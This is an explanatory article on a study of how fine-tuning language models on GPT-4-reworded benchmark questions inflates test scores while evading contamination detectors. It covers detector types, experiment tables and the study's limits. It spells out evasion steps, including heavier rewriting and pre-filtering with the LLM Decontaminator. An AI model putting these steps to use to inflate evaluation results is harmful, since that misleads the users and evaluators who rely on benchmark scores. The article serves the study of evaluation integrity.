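# Evasive Augmentation Learning: how training on rephrased test questions gets past contamination detectors

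## What contamination is, who causes it and what detectors assume

Evasive Augmentation Learning (EAL) raises a language model's test scores by training it on reworded copies of the test questions, to avoid detection by tools that look for leaked questions. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the technique. When each reworded question was repeated five times in training, the average accuracy of five models on those test questions rose by 9 to 15 percentage points, while detectors that examine only the finished model did little better than guessing.

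A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers and their customers use to score and compare models. The ETH group worked with four well-known ones. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice exams, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. Benchmark makers usually publish the questions so that anyone can test a new model on them. A high score on GSM8K matters because it suggests that the model will also solve new problems of the same kind.

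If the model saw the test questions in training, its score is not good evidence of how well it handles new ones. In *data contamination worries*, Reiter (2024) gives the example of a summarization model that could score perfectly by memorizing the test articles, in which case an evaluator would learn nothing about how well it summarizes new articles.

Test questions can enter the training data at two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web, where there are many copies of public benchmarks. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a far smaller collection, typically instructions paired with good responses. Because pretraining teaches the model to predict every word of a document, the model may memorize any test question the document contains. The fine-tuning that Dekoninck and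 colleagues used raises only the probability of the answer given the question, so they expect the model not to memorize the question's wording. That makes contamination harder to detect when it happens in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also much cheaper than pretraining, and because less training follows it, the model has less chance to forget what it learned.

Reiter points to leaks that don't involve scraping. A researcher who pastes a reference text into a chatbot so that it can grade another text may be giving the model's developer that reference text as future training data. A model with web search can also access published test material during the test.

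### The definitions, and what they leave out

The paper exists in three versions, and its definitions changed between them. Dekoninck and colleagues posted the first version on 5 February 2024 and the second on 12 February. The third drops the name EAL. The February experiments mainly used one small model, Microsoft's Phi-2, with repeats on two others, while the third version covers five models and gives error ranges. It dates from August 2024 or later, because Microsoft released one of the five models, Phi-3.5-mini, that month. No conference or journal seems to have published the paper. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, and the citation on the research group's own page for the paper gives no venue.

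D is the set of items in the training data, and D′ is the set of questions in the benchmark. Sample-level contamination occurs when a particular benchmark question x is in the training data (x ∈ D). Benchmark-level contamination occurs when at least one benchmark question is in the training data (D′ ∩ D ≠ ∅).

A developer who knows exactly which questions leaked can set them aside and report a score on the rest. But any mistake in sorting the questions distorts that score, and a model that trained on half of a benchmark may improve on the other half too. The benchmark-level notion covers only whether the model's score is comparable with that of a model that never saw the test, not how many questions leaked or how much they helped.

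One leaked question among thousands meets the benchmark-level definition, though it could hardly change the score. The revision therefore also uses the term "problematic" contamination for cases where training on benchmark material significantly improves performance. Experiments are needed to find out how much leakage that takes. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues dispute the common assumption that a small leak invalidates a benchmark result. They measured the effect of leaked examples while varying model size, the amount of training text and the number of times the model saw each example, up to 144.

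The set notation misses rephrased test questions. For example, an invented test question might read, "A baker sells 12 loaves at 3 dollars each. How much does she earn?" A developer might instead train on, "Loaves cost three dollars apiece at a bakery, and a dozen went this morning. What were the takings?" The second text poses the same problem but is a different item. The original x is therefore not in D, the intersection of D and D′ is empty, and the training data is clean under both definitions.

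The February version addressed this gap in one sentence, which included data augmentation as part of training. Data augmentation means making altered copies of training items to get more material from them. On that reading, a developer who rewords a test question and trains on the copy has trained on the test question. The revision omits the sentence, so its formal definitions no longer strictly cover the attack the paper is about.

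The ETH group's intent is still clear enough. In the February text, they write that contamination also occurs when the training data includes "semantically equivalent samples", and they argue that rewording must count as contamination because it raises scores. Three of them later built a detector based on the effect on performance, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024). The problem with judging by effect is that honest practice on similar problems also raises scores. The group's heavier form of rewording gives a mathematics problem a new story, new names and new numbers, which makes it look much like an ordinary exercise on the same topic. The remaining difference is that somebody started from the test question, and an outsider who sees only the finished model, or even the training data, may have no way to tell.

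### Four kinds of provider

Contamination can happen without bad intent, and earlier researchers who built detectors mostly assumed that model providers, the companies and groups that train and release models, act in good faith. Dekoninck and colleagues thought this assumption unwise, given the money and competition involved in having the best model. They sort providers by how they handle benchmark questions.

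A *proactive* provider does enough to keep test questions out of the training data. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 team checked its training data for overlap with benchmarks and removed the matching items before training, one of the few such cases the paper identifies.

An *honest-but-negligent* provider trains on test questions unintentionally because it does too little to exclude them. For example, it might scrape a code-sharing site and collect a test file without checking for one. It can also train on reworded questions by accident. It might buy or generate synthetic data from another company's model that was trained on the benchmark, or use a paraphrasing tool to expand its own data without realizing that the data contains test questions.

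An *openly malicious* provider deliberately trains on benchmark questions to raise its score, for instance by copying the GSM8K test file into its fine-tuning data. "Openly" means that the provider does nothing to its data or training to evade detectors, though it need not tell anyone what it did.

An *evasively malicious* provider does make such changes. The technique was already public when the ETH paper came out. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!* (2023) describes the Llama-rephraser, a model with 13 billion parameters that LMSYS trained on paraphrased and translated test questions. It matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on major benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, and LMSYS found no contamination when it applied OpenAI's own checking method. LMSYS disclosed the technique in the same post, so it was not acting maliciously. The ETH group went on to ask what a malicious provider who knows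 the detectors would do, and then tested a range of detectors against that approach.

The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between these categories are blurry. A provider who filters sensibly but incompletely, for example, falls between proactive and negligent. Outsiders also can't see a provider's intentions, and an accidental leak misleads a customer reading a leaderboard as much as a deliberate one does. The classification is useful for evaluating detectors, because a test on unaltered benchmark questions shows how well a detector catches carelessness or crude cheating but not whether it would catch a provider who is trying to evade it.

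### What providers reported in 2024

In early 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues read the papers and reports that accompanied well-known models and training datasets to find out where real providers stood on contamination. The models dated from 2020 to 2023, so the review describes that period.

Two findings gave reason to suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into training data. Sainz and colleagues showed in 2023 that common training datasets contained a great deal of benchmark material. Li and Flanigan found that most models did significantly better on benchmarks that predated them than on later ones, as one would expect if the models had trained on the older questions.

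Most of the documents described no active decontamination. The researchers listed the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, Claude 2, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon among these, and concluded that most providers were probably honest-but-negligent. Several of the documents did report deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data because this is thought to make models better. It does not remove a test question that occurs only once.

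*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* identifies only three works that describe proactive measures. The GPT-3 team and a smaller fine-tuning project by Lee and colleagues removed benchmark items before training. Google's PaLM report describes only a search for a "canary string", a unique run of characters that the makers of the BIG-bench benchmark wanted in every document containing their questions. The search catches only copies that still carry the string, so anyone who pastes a question without it, or rewords the question, defeats the filter, even unintentionally. The paper also lists PaLM among the models with no active measures, which shows that its authors saw little value in the canary search.

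Much more often, providers trained the model first, then checked which benchmark questions overlapped with the training data and reported a score on the rest. The paper criticizes this approach because its experiments show that partial contamination can also raise scores on the supposedly clean questions. It also objects that outsiders could not repeat the analysis, since providers released neither the training data nor a list of the questions they had kept.

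The paper judges companies negligent based on what they published, but a company may filter its data without writing about it. The paper partly allows for this by calling its classifications likely. Its complaint about reproducibility is better supported because it holds whatever the companies did in private. Readers of the companies' reports could not compare two models' scores and know that the comparison was fair.

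### What detectors need in order to work

If providers' own accounts are not enough, someone has to test the models. Sample-level detection, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, has long been studied in privacy research as membership inference. Benchmark-level detection is newer, and it takes more than running a sample-level detector on every question. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions will flag about 50 in a clean benchmark of 1,000, and a small real leak would be hard to distinguish from those false positives.

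Dekoninck and colleagues classify the methods by what each one requires, most obviously access. The table in their February text covers 23 earlier works, which divide as follows.

| Access | What the tester can examine | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs only | 6 |
| Grey-box | Outputs and the probabilities behind them | 10 |
| White-box | All of the model's weights | 0 |
| Training-data access ("oracle access" in the paper) | The training data itself | 7 |

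Black-box methods matter most for models available only through a company's online service. They typically compare the model's performance on the benchmark with its performance on other data, or check whether it can reproduce a question word for word. Grey-box methods mostly use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, which is low for text the model has memorized. They work with any model whose weights are public, and with some online services that reveal probabilities. The authors knew of no method that uses the weights themselves.

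Training-data access is the most powerful kind, because the tester can search for the test questions directly. The search is still difficult when the training data includes a large part of the web. The bigger drawback is that providers seldom publish their training data, so in practice only the provider under suspicion can run this check.

Three of the 23 works also rely on *metadata*, meaning information about a benchmark other than its questions. A model that has memorized a benchmark file may have learned the dataset's name or the order of its questions, and either would be strong evidence of a leak. But developers routinely shuffle their data, which destroys the order, and they often cut it into pieces too short to link a question with its dataset's name. A malicious provider can also delete the metadata.

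Another five need a *reference model*, a comparable model known to be clean. A text may have low perplexity because it is simple, and a second model helps to tell simplicity from memorization. Comparable clean models are hard to find, and Mattern and colleagues showed that results vary widely with the choice of reference. Four more works do without a reference model but need a threshold, a score above which a question counts as leaked. That threshold is hard to set sensibly without a clean model to calibrate it on.

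Nearly all the methods also assume that the benchmark text went into training verbatim, or with trivial changes such as extra line breaks. This holds for 21 of the 23 works in the February table and 26 of the 28 in the revised one. Even CleanEval, which tests models on reworded questions, depends on this assumption, because rewording removes a cheating model's advantage only if the model trained on the original wording. The authors consider the assumption fair for pretraining, where text mostly appears as it was published. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, where developers paraphrase data for ordinary reasons.

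In a later survey, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) similarly observe that detection methods rest on specific assumptions that may not hold in every setting. An evasive provider can choose a setting in which those assumptions fail. Preparing questions for fine-tuning routinely removes their metadata, the training data stays private, and rewording removes the verbatim text.

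Only two works in the table do not assume verbatim text. Yang and colleagues (2023) use a language model to judge whether training items are rewordings of benchmark questions, which requires access to the training data. Shi and colleagues (2023) use a variant of perplexity based on the least likely words in a text. Their method needs only the model's probabilities, and they had found that it still worked under some paraphrasing. This made it the most promising option for an outsider without access to the training data.

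## The fine-tuning experiments: how far rephrased questions raise scores

Rewording a test question hides it from a search for the original text, but it helps a cheating provider only if training on the reworded version still raises the score. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 reword benchmark questions and answers, then fine-tuned smaller models on the reworded items, mixed with a much larger amount of training data unrelated to the benchmark.

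Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a rewrite in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. In the original question, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books, 80 pages make an inch, and the task is to find the average number of pages per book. In the paraphrase, Maria has "a pile of tomes whose combined spine thickness measures 12 inches", and the task is to find the mean number of pages per volume. The solution to both is 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160. A model that has learned to answer 160 to Maria's problem has a good chance of answering 160 to Jack's.

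In the ETH experiments, GPT-4 also rewrote the answers and sometimes added to them. An official MMLU answer is just the correct option, but the rewritten version also included step-by-step reasoning leading to it, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The ETH group chose fine-tuning over pretraining because contamination during fine-tuning is harder to detect, less likely to be forgotten and much cheaper. Each training run took about two hours and the whole study about six weeks on one Nvidia H100 processor.

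### How the group set up the comparison

The revised paper covers five models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and Microsoft's Phi-2, Phi-3-small and Phi-3.5-mini. The group used the full test sets of GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge. They used only the first seven MMLU subjects in alphabetical order, abstract algebra to college chemistry, to keep that set about the same size as the others.

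The researchers randomly split each benchmark into a seen half, which they included in the training data, and an unseen half, which they left out. Every training set had 25,000 items. The seen half appeared either once or five times, making up about 2% or 10% of the set, and the rest came from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and responses. They trained some models on the original questions, as an openly malicious provider would, and others on GPT-4's rewrites. They also trained a clean baseline on OpenOrca items alone. Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's scores, so the fair comparison is with this baseline rather than the model as originally released.

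All the models then took the test in its original wording. For GSM8K, the scoring program took the last number in the model's response as its answer. For MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the model wrote a free-form answer, and the program chose the option that shared the most wording with it. TruthfulQA required no written answer, and a question counted as correct if the model gave at least one true answer a higher probability than every false one.

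### Scores after five repetitions

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the four benchmarks, when the seen half appeared five times in training. The error range is about 2 points either way.

| Model | Clean baseline, seen half | Clean baseline, unseen half | Original questions, seen half | Original questions, unseen half | Rephrased questions, seen half | Rephrased questions, unseen half |
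|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 53.8 | 92.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.3 | 40.1 | 95.4 | 46.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Phi-2 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 85.6 | 52.2 | 58.1 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3-small | 61.6 | 59.0 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 54.9 | 53.4 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 65.7 |
| **Average gain over baseline** | | | **+36** | **+9** | **+13** | **+7** |

Training on the original questions raised accuracy on the seen half by 36 points on average, and training on the rephrased questions raised it by 13. An evasive provider therefore gives up almost two-thirds of the possible gain, but the rest is still enough to change a ranking. Phi-2 trained on the rephrased questions scored 58.1% on the seen half, ahead of the clean version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model about three times its size.

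Training once on the rephrased questions raised scores by nearly 10 points on the seen half and 7 points on the unseen half. Repeating the training four more times added about 3 points on the seen half and, on average, nothing on the unseen half. One would expect this if repetition mainly helps the model remember particular problems.

Training on rephrased questions did not always raise scores. On TruthfulQA, one exposure lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on the seen half from 60.7% to 51.4%, and after five it was 58.2%, still below the baseline. Phi-3-small fell from 57.0% to 50.9% after one exposure but reached 61.9% after five. On the unseen half, both models stayed below their baselines even after five exposures. One exposure to the original TruthfulQA questions lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy about as much as the rephrased ones did, so the authors suspect that fine-tuning works less well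 for these models on this benchmark.

When Phi-3-small was trained on the original questions, its score on the unseen half of ARC-Challenge rose from 71.7% to 88.1% after one exposure, then fell to 26.0% after five, about what guessing among four options would give. Its score on the seen half also fell below the baseline. That training run probably damaged the model's ability to answer in a usable form. The failure lowers the table's averages for original questions, so they understate how much training on those questions usually raised scores.

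### Why leaving out the leaked questions is not enough

A leak can inflate a model's score even on questions that did not leak. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on rephrased questions raised its accuracy on the seen half from 55.1% to 64.0%, a gain of 8.9 points. Accuracy on the unseen half, which was not in the fine-tuning data in any form, rose from 53.8% to 58.4%. That increase, 4.7 points before rounding, was about half the gain on the seen half.

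Suppose a provider knows exactly which questions leaked and reports only the 58.4%. Every question behind that figure is clean by the usual definition, but the same model would have scored 53.8% without the leak. A competitor's clean model that scored 56% would wrongly rank below it.

Comparing the two halves doesn't reveal the full inflation either. After contamination, Llama scored 5.6 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen half, up from 1.3 points before. The difference suggests that the leak added 4.3 points, less than half of the true 8.9, because scores on the unseen half also rose. Measuring the full effect requires a clean version of the same model, which outsiders rarely have.

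The share of the gain that reached the unseen half varied widely between models. It was 9.3 of 10.2 points for Phi-3-small and 2.1 of 15.2 for Mistral-7B, where the 2.1 points are within the margin of error. Later experiments also disagree about held-out questions: Lan and colleagues saw no rise, while Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured gains of 10 to 11 points. So nobody can correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount.

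### A much smaller leak

Half a benchmark is a lot to leak by accident, so Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the test on Phi-2 with a smaller leak, closer to what a careless provider might face. They included only 5% of each benchmark, once, and these questions made up about 0.2% of the training data. The table shows percentage accuracy on the other 95% of each benchmark, with the paper's error ranges.

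| Benchmark | Clean baseline | After training on original questions | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.9 ± 2.3 | 25.3 ± 2.4 | 37.3 ± 2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.9 ± 3.4 | 41.0 ± 3.5 | 43.3 ± 3.4 |
| MMLU (seven subjects) | 43.6 ± 3.2 | 43.6 ± 3.1 | 48.3 ± 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.0 ± 3.0 | 63.7 ± 2.9 | 65.4 ± 2.8 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so 5% is about 66. After training once on rewritten versions of those 66, Phi-2 solved roughly 155 more of the other 1,253. Training on the same problems in their original wording made almost no difference.

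The samples of leaked questions are so small that most of the changes in accuracy on them could be chance. MMLU is an exception. A single exposure to the original versions raised Phi-2's accuracy on the leaked questions from 44% to 76%, while its accuracy on the rest of the exam stayed at 43.6%. Phi-2 had apparently learned little beyond those answers.

The authors suggest that rewording may make training more efficient, because the model has to learn more general features to do well on the original questions. But the model also trained on answers that GPT-4 had written, so rewording was not the only change.

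### What the rewritten answers may have taught

GPT-4's answers may have taught the models a better way to reason, or just a way of answering that suits the scoring program. Either could raise scores on the whole benchmark without leaked test content. The ETH group did not train a control model on similar GPT-4-written questions and answers unrelated to the test, which could have ruled this out. The clean baseline is only a partial substitute. It was trained on OpenOrca, whose responses were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it had seen plenty of machine-written text, but not a concentrated set of worked answers to school mathematics or science exam questions.

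Several of the group's own results suggest that the rewritten answers taught something general, though this is an inference. After training on 66 rewritten GSM8K problems, Phi-2 scored 37.3% on the questions it had not seen. After training on about 660, it scored 35.2%. If the gain came from knowledge of the test's contents, ten times as many test questions should have helped more. A model can learn a style of working from a few dozen examples, after which more examples add little.

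Some gains are also suspiciously large. One exposure to rephrased ARC-Challenge questions raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on the unseen half from 54.8% to 84.2%. The model can hardly have learned that much science from fewer than 600 questions. More likely, it could already answer many of the questions and learned to state its answers in a form that the scoring program could match to the right option.

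The gains also differ by benchmark in a way that fits this explanation. The gains below are averaged over the five models, with five repetitions of the rephrased questions.

| Benchmark | Gain on seen half (points) | Gain on unseen half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| MMLU (seven subjects) | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.3 | −0.2 |

Scores on the unseen half rose on the three benchmarks where the model has to write an answer. They did not rise on TruthfulQA, where scoring depends only on the probabilities of ready-made answers and a new writing style would help little. Training on TruthfulQA's original questions, however, raised scores on the unseen half by 11 points. The original answers may share habits of phrasing that a model can learn and that GPT-4's rewriting removed. With only four benchmarks, though, other differences between them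 could explain the pattern.

The experiment closest to the missing control is in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B that already follows instructions, on 1,000 questions from GSM8K's official training set, which developers may legitimately use, and on no test questions. The model scored 41.3% on the test before this training, 43.4% after training with human-written answers, and 59.7% after training with GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

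That is a gain of 18 points with no leak. Ren and colleagues also tried something close to the ETH group's method of having GPT-4 rework existing answers. When GPT-4 added step-by-step detail to the human-written solutions but kept their style, the model scored 50.6%, a gain of about 9 points. The same model's GSM8K score also rose, to 55.3%, after training on algebra problems from a different benchmark, MATH, with GPT-4's answers. With the human-written answers to those problems, it scored only 26.4%, well below where it started.

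Ren and colleagues attribute much of the effect to familiarity. Text written by one language model tends to have low perplexity for another, and they argue that this makes it easier to learn from. Extra detail does not explain the effect, since GPT-4's longer step-by-step answers generally worked less well than its direct ones. The effect also depends on the model. Llama-2-13B-chat gained only about 8 points from GPT-4's answers to the GSM8K questions, and nothing on GSM8K from its answers to the algebra problems.

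None of this explains all of the ETH result. The group split each benchmark at random into seen and unseen halves, so a better way of reasoning or answering should help both about equally. After five repetitions of the rephrased questions, scores rose by an average of 13 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. The 6-point difference must come from training on those particular questions, which is good evidence that paraphrased test questions inflate a score. The cause of the 7-point gain common to both halves is less clear.

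A control experiment could replace the rewritten test questions with the same number of GPT-4 rewrites from another source, such as GSM8K's official training set, and leave everything else unchanged. If the score on the unseen half still rose by about 7 points, that part of the gain would be the ordinary benefit of practising on well-written answers, which an honest provider could get too. If the score stayed at the baseline, the gain must come from the test questions, and the paper's interpretation would be right. A result in between would show how much of the rise came from each.

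The answer might depend on the practice questions chosen. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different performance. A convincing control would therefore need several sets of practice questions, each close to the benchmark in topic, difficulty and form.

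## Whether the detectors noticed

A cheating provider benefits from higher scores only if outsiders cannot trace them to the test questions. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore ran existing detectors on the models they had fine-tuned on the original questions and on those they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's rewrites. They knew which half of each benchmark was in the training data, so they could check every result.

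### How the sample-level detectors work

The revised paper tests seven detectors that check one question at a time. Each detector computes a score from the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and flags the question as leaked if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is perplexity. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed an attacker who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular record. The larger the model's error on the record, the likelier the attacker is to call it new. For a language model, the usual measure of error is perplexity, which Carlini and colleagues define in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) as

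exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. For a text the model can recite, the perplexity is close to 1.

Because simple text also has low perplexity, the other detectors try to correct for how easy a text is.

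*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) presents a test that uses only the least likely tokens in a text, the bottom 20% in the paper's experiments. Memorized text usually contains fewer very unlikely tokens than new text. In the invented question about a baker who sells 12 loaves, nothing before the number 12 makes it predictable, so if the model gives it a high probability, that suggests the model was trained on the question.

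Another correction compares the text's probability under the suspect model with its probability under a reference model, a similar model that never trained on the text. Easy text is probable under both, while memorized text is much more probable under the suspect model. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) applied this comparison to a model trained on hospital notes. At a 10% false positive rate, it identified 79% of the notes used in training, while a test that used only the suspect model's error identified 16%.

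Carlini and colleagues compare a text's perplexity with that of its lowercase version, so they don't need a second model. A model that has memorized a passage has presumably memorized its capitalization too, so lowercasing the passage should raise the perplexity more than it would for new text.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, put passages that the model has never seen in front of the text and measure how much less probable the text becomes. They found a larger drop for text from the training data. Their score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens with the added passages, divided by the average without them. Both averages are negative, so a larger proportional drop gives a higher score. For example, a memorized question that goes from −1.0 to −1.3 scores 1.3, while a new one that goes from −2.0 to −2.1 scores 1.05. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models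 via Expectation Maximization* (2024) points out that this method assumes the tester has passages known to be unseen. Xie and colleagues consider such passages easy to find, since a tester can use texts newer than the model.

The last two detectors are Zhang and Wu's method and Min-K%++. Min-K%++ refines Shi and colleagues' test by comparing each token's probability with those of the alternatives at the same position. *Gap-K%* (2026) still counts both Min-K%++ and the original test among the state-of-the-art methods.

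Each of the seven scores applies to one exact string of words. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) still defines the task as predicting whether a given token sequence is in the training corpus. By this definition, a detector is correct to report a test question as unseen if the model trained only on a reworded version.

Shi and colleagues tested their method on Wikipedia articles and found evidence that it survives some paraphrasing. They compared articles about events from before 2017, which the models had trained on, with articles about events from 2023, which the models could not have seen. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase both sets. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random training text above a random new one, where guessing scores 0.5. Paraphrasing lowered the AUC only slightly, for instance from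 0.76 to 0.74 for GPT-NeoX-20B.

But a model trained before 2023 has seen much text about the older events and none about the newer ones. Articles about the older events may therefore be more predictable in any wording, even if the model has memorized none of them. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their method averaged an AUC of about 0.9 on the Wikipedia articles, but on a collection where the seen and unseen texts closely resemble each other, it and the six methods they compared it with averaged between 0.52 and 0.59. The ETH experiments avoid this problem because a random split makes the two halves of a benchmark alike.

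### How many leaked questions they caught

A detector could catch every leaked question by flagging everything, so a fair comparison must hold the false alarm rate fixed. For example, with 500 leaked questions and 500 clean ones, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 25 of the clean questions, or 5%, and then counts how many leaked questions it flags. If it flags 200, its true positive rate at 5% false positives is 40%. A detector that guesses would also flag about 25 of the leaked questions, so chance is 5%.

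The seven detectors flagged 14% to 40% of the questions when Llama-3.1-8B had trained five times on the originals, and 4% to 7.5% when it had trained on rephrased versions. In the example, a detector would flag 20 to 38 of the 500 leaked questions after rephrasing, alongside 25 false alarms.

The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates among the seven detectors, in percent, after five repetitions. The rates are averages over the four benchmarks.

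| Model | Trained on original questions | Trained on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 to 40 | 4 to 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 to 34 | 4 to 7.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5 to 46 | 4 to 7 |
| Phi-3-small | 5 to 14 | 5 to 6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 6 to 7 | 4 to 6 |

The results for Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 are good evidence that rewording hides a leak. On each model, at least one detector caught a third or more of the original questions, but none caught more than 7.5% of the rephrased ones. The Phi-3.5-mini results add almost no evidence, because the detectors failed there even without rewording. Every detector caught less than 8% of the questions that the model had been trained on verbatim five times, although that training had raised its accuracy on them by 28 points.

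Accidental leaks are often harder to detect than deliberate ones, because the model may see each question only once. When the four models other than Llama had seen the original questions once, the best detector caught between 6% and 15% of those questions. Shi and colleagues had already found that detection gets harder when a text is short, as most benchmark questions are, when it appears rarely in training, and when each training step changes the model less.

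In the first version of the ETH paper, with false positives limited to 1%, no detector caught more than 1.6% of the rephrased questions on Phi-2, compared with up to 21% of the originals. That version also included a simple test for outsiders who can see only a model's answers, based on how closely each answer matched the official one. Even when Phi-2 had been trained on the original questions five times, this test caught less than 6% of them.

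### Tests of a whole benchmark

Most benchmark-level methods depend on metadata, which fine-tuning data lacks. The ETH group tested the two that don't.

The first, DPCC, is a tool that Shi released in 2023. People have used it on models connected with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. DPCC uses a reference model to make several altered copies of each question, then checks how many of the copies have higher perplexity than the original. If the model has memorized the original wording, nearly all the copies should have higher perplexity. The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.85 counts as contamination.

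No version of Llama-3.1-8B crossed that threshold, not even the one trained five times on the original questions. The GSM8K scores of the other models show why a single threshold works badly.

| Model | Clean baseline | Original questions, five times | Rephrased questions, five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Phi-3-small | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
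| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The clean Mistral baseline would fail the test, while the Phi-3-small model that trained on the answers would pass easily. On ARC-Challenge, none of these four models scored above 0.16, whatever the training data. A tester with the clean baseline could set a lower threshold for each model and would then catch most of the verbatim leaks on GSM8K. Rephrased questions would still be hard to detect, because training on them raised the score for Phi-3.5-mini and lowered it for Phi-2.

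The second, CleanEval, scores the models again on a reworded benchmark, where memorizing the original wording should no longer help. The CleanEval paper did not fully specify how to reword the questions, so Dekoninck and colleagues wrote their own version using GPT-4. The table shows how many points each contaminated model gained over its clean baseline on the seen half, after five repetitions.

| Model | Trained on originals: original test | Trained on originals: reworded test | Trained on rewrites: original test | Trained on rewrites: reworded test |
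|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Phi-2 | 43 | 33 | 15 | 15 |
| Phi-3-small | 16 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 28 | 19 | 15 | 11 |

Rewording removed only about 10 of the 36 points that the models had gained, on average, from training on the original questions. CleanEval therefore doesn't restore a fair comparison even for crude cheating, but the fall in score is a useful warning. The Llama model trained on the original questions dropped from 93% to 82% when the wording changed, while its clean baseline stayed at 55%. The Llama model trained on rewrites showed no such drop, scoring 64.0% on the original wording and 63.5% on the new wording.

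The authors describe the advantage from rephrased questions as unchanged. This is accurate for four of the models, but on Phi-3.5-mini the advantage shrank by about 4 points, which is close to the margin of error.

GPT-4 wrote both the training rewrites and the reworded test, so a model might have done well on the test because it had learned GPT-4's phrasing. The scores give little sign of this. Models trained on GPT-4's rewrites did about as well on the original test as on the reworded one, and the two Phi-3 models did slightly better on the original.

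### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data usually searches it for word sequences that also appear in the benchmark. The ETH group used the strictest rule they knew of, under which a single shared sequence of eight words counts as a match.

The stronger method is the LLM Decontaminator, a language-model judge from Yang and colleagues. Comparing 25,000 training items with the 1,319 questions of GSM8K gives about 33 million pairs, too many for the model to check, so a faster search first picks out the likely candidates. The judge detected over 97% of the ordinary paraphrases, the same kind that had evaded the detectors that lack access to the training data.

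The group then had GPT-4 rewrite the questions more heavily. Matching word sequences caught less than 1% of these versions. The judge caught 12% on MMLU, 21% on GSM8K, 29% on ARC-Challenge and 50% on TruthfulQA. Before training, Dekoninck and colleagues ran the same judge and discarded whatever it flagged, as a provider could. Training on the remaining questions still raised scores, though for most models the gain was smaller than with the ordinary paraphrases.

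The judge may not have missed anything in those cases. The heavier rewriting could give mathematics problems new stories and numbers, and could change which misconception a TruthfulQA question asks about. That makes it a different question, so a judge looking for rewordings arguably should not flag it.

### How far the "all detectors" claim holds

The February version claims that the technique evades all current detection methods. The revised paper lists 28 works but tests only 11 methods, and it rules out others by argument. Some of the arguments are convincing, such as the one about metadata. Another concerns a method by Deng and colleagues, which checks whether a model remembers the wrong options of a multiple-choice question, but the rewrites had left those options out.

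Other omissions are harder to justify. The group did not run a test by Mattern and colleagues that compares a text's perplexity with that of slightly altered versions, though none of the paper's reasons for exclusion applies to it. The test probably would have failed too, since it did slightly worse than plain perplexity in Shi and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia articles.

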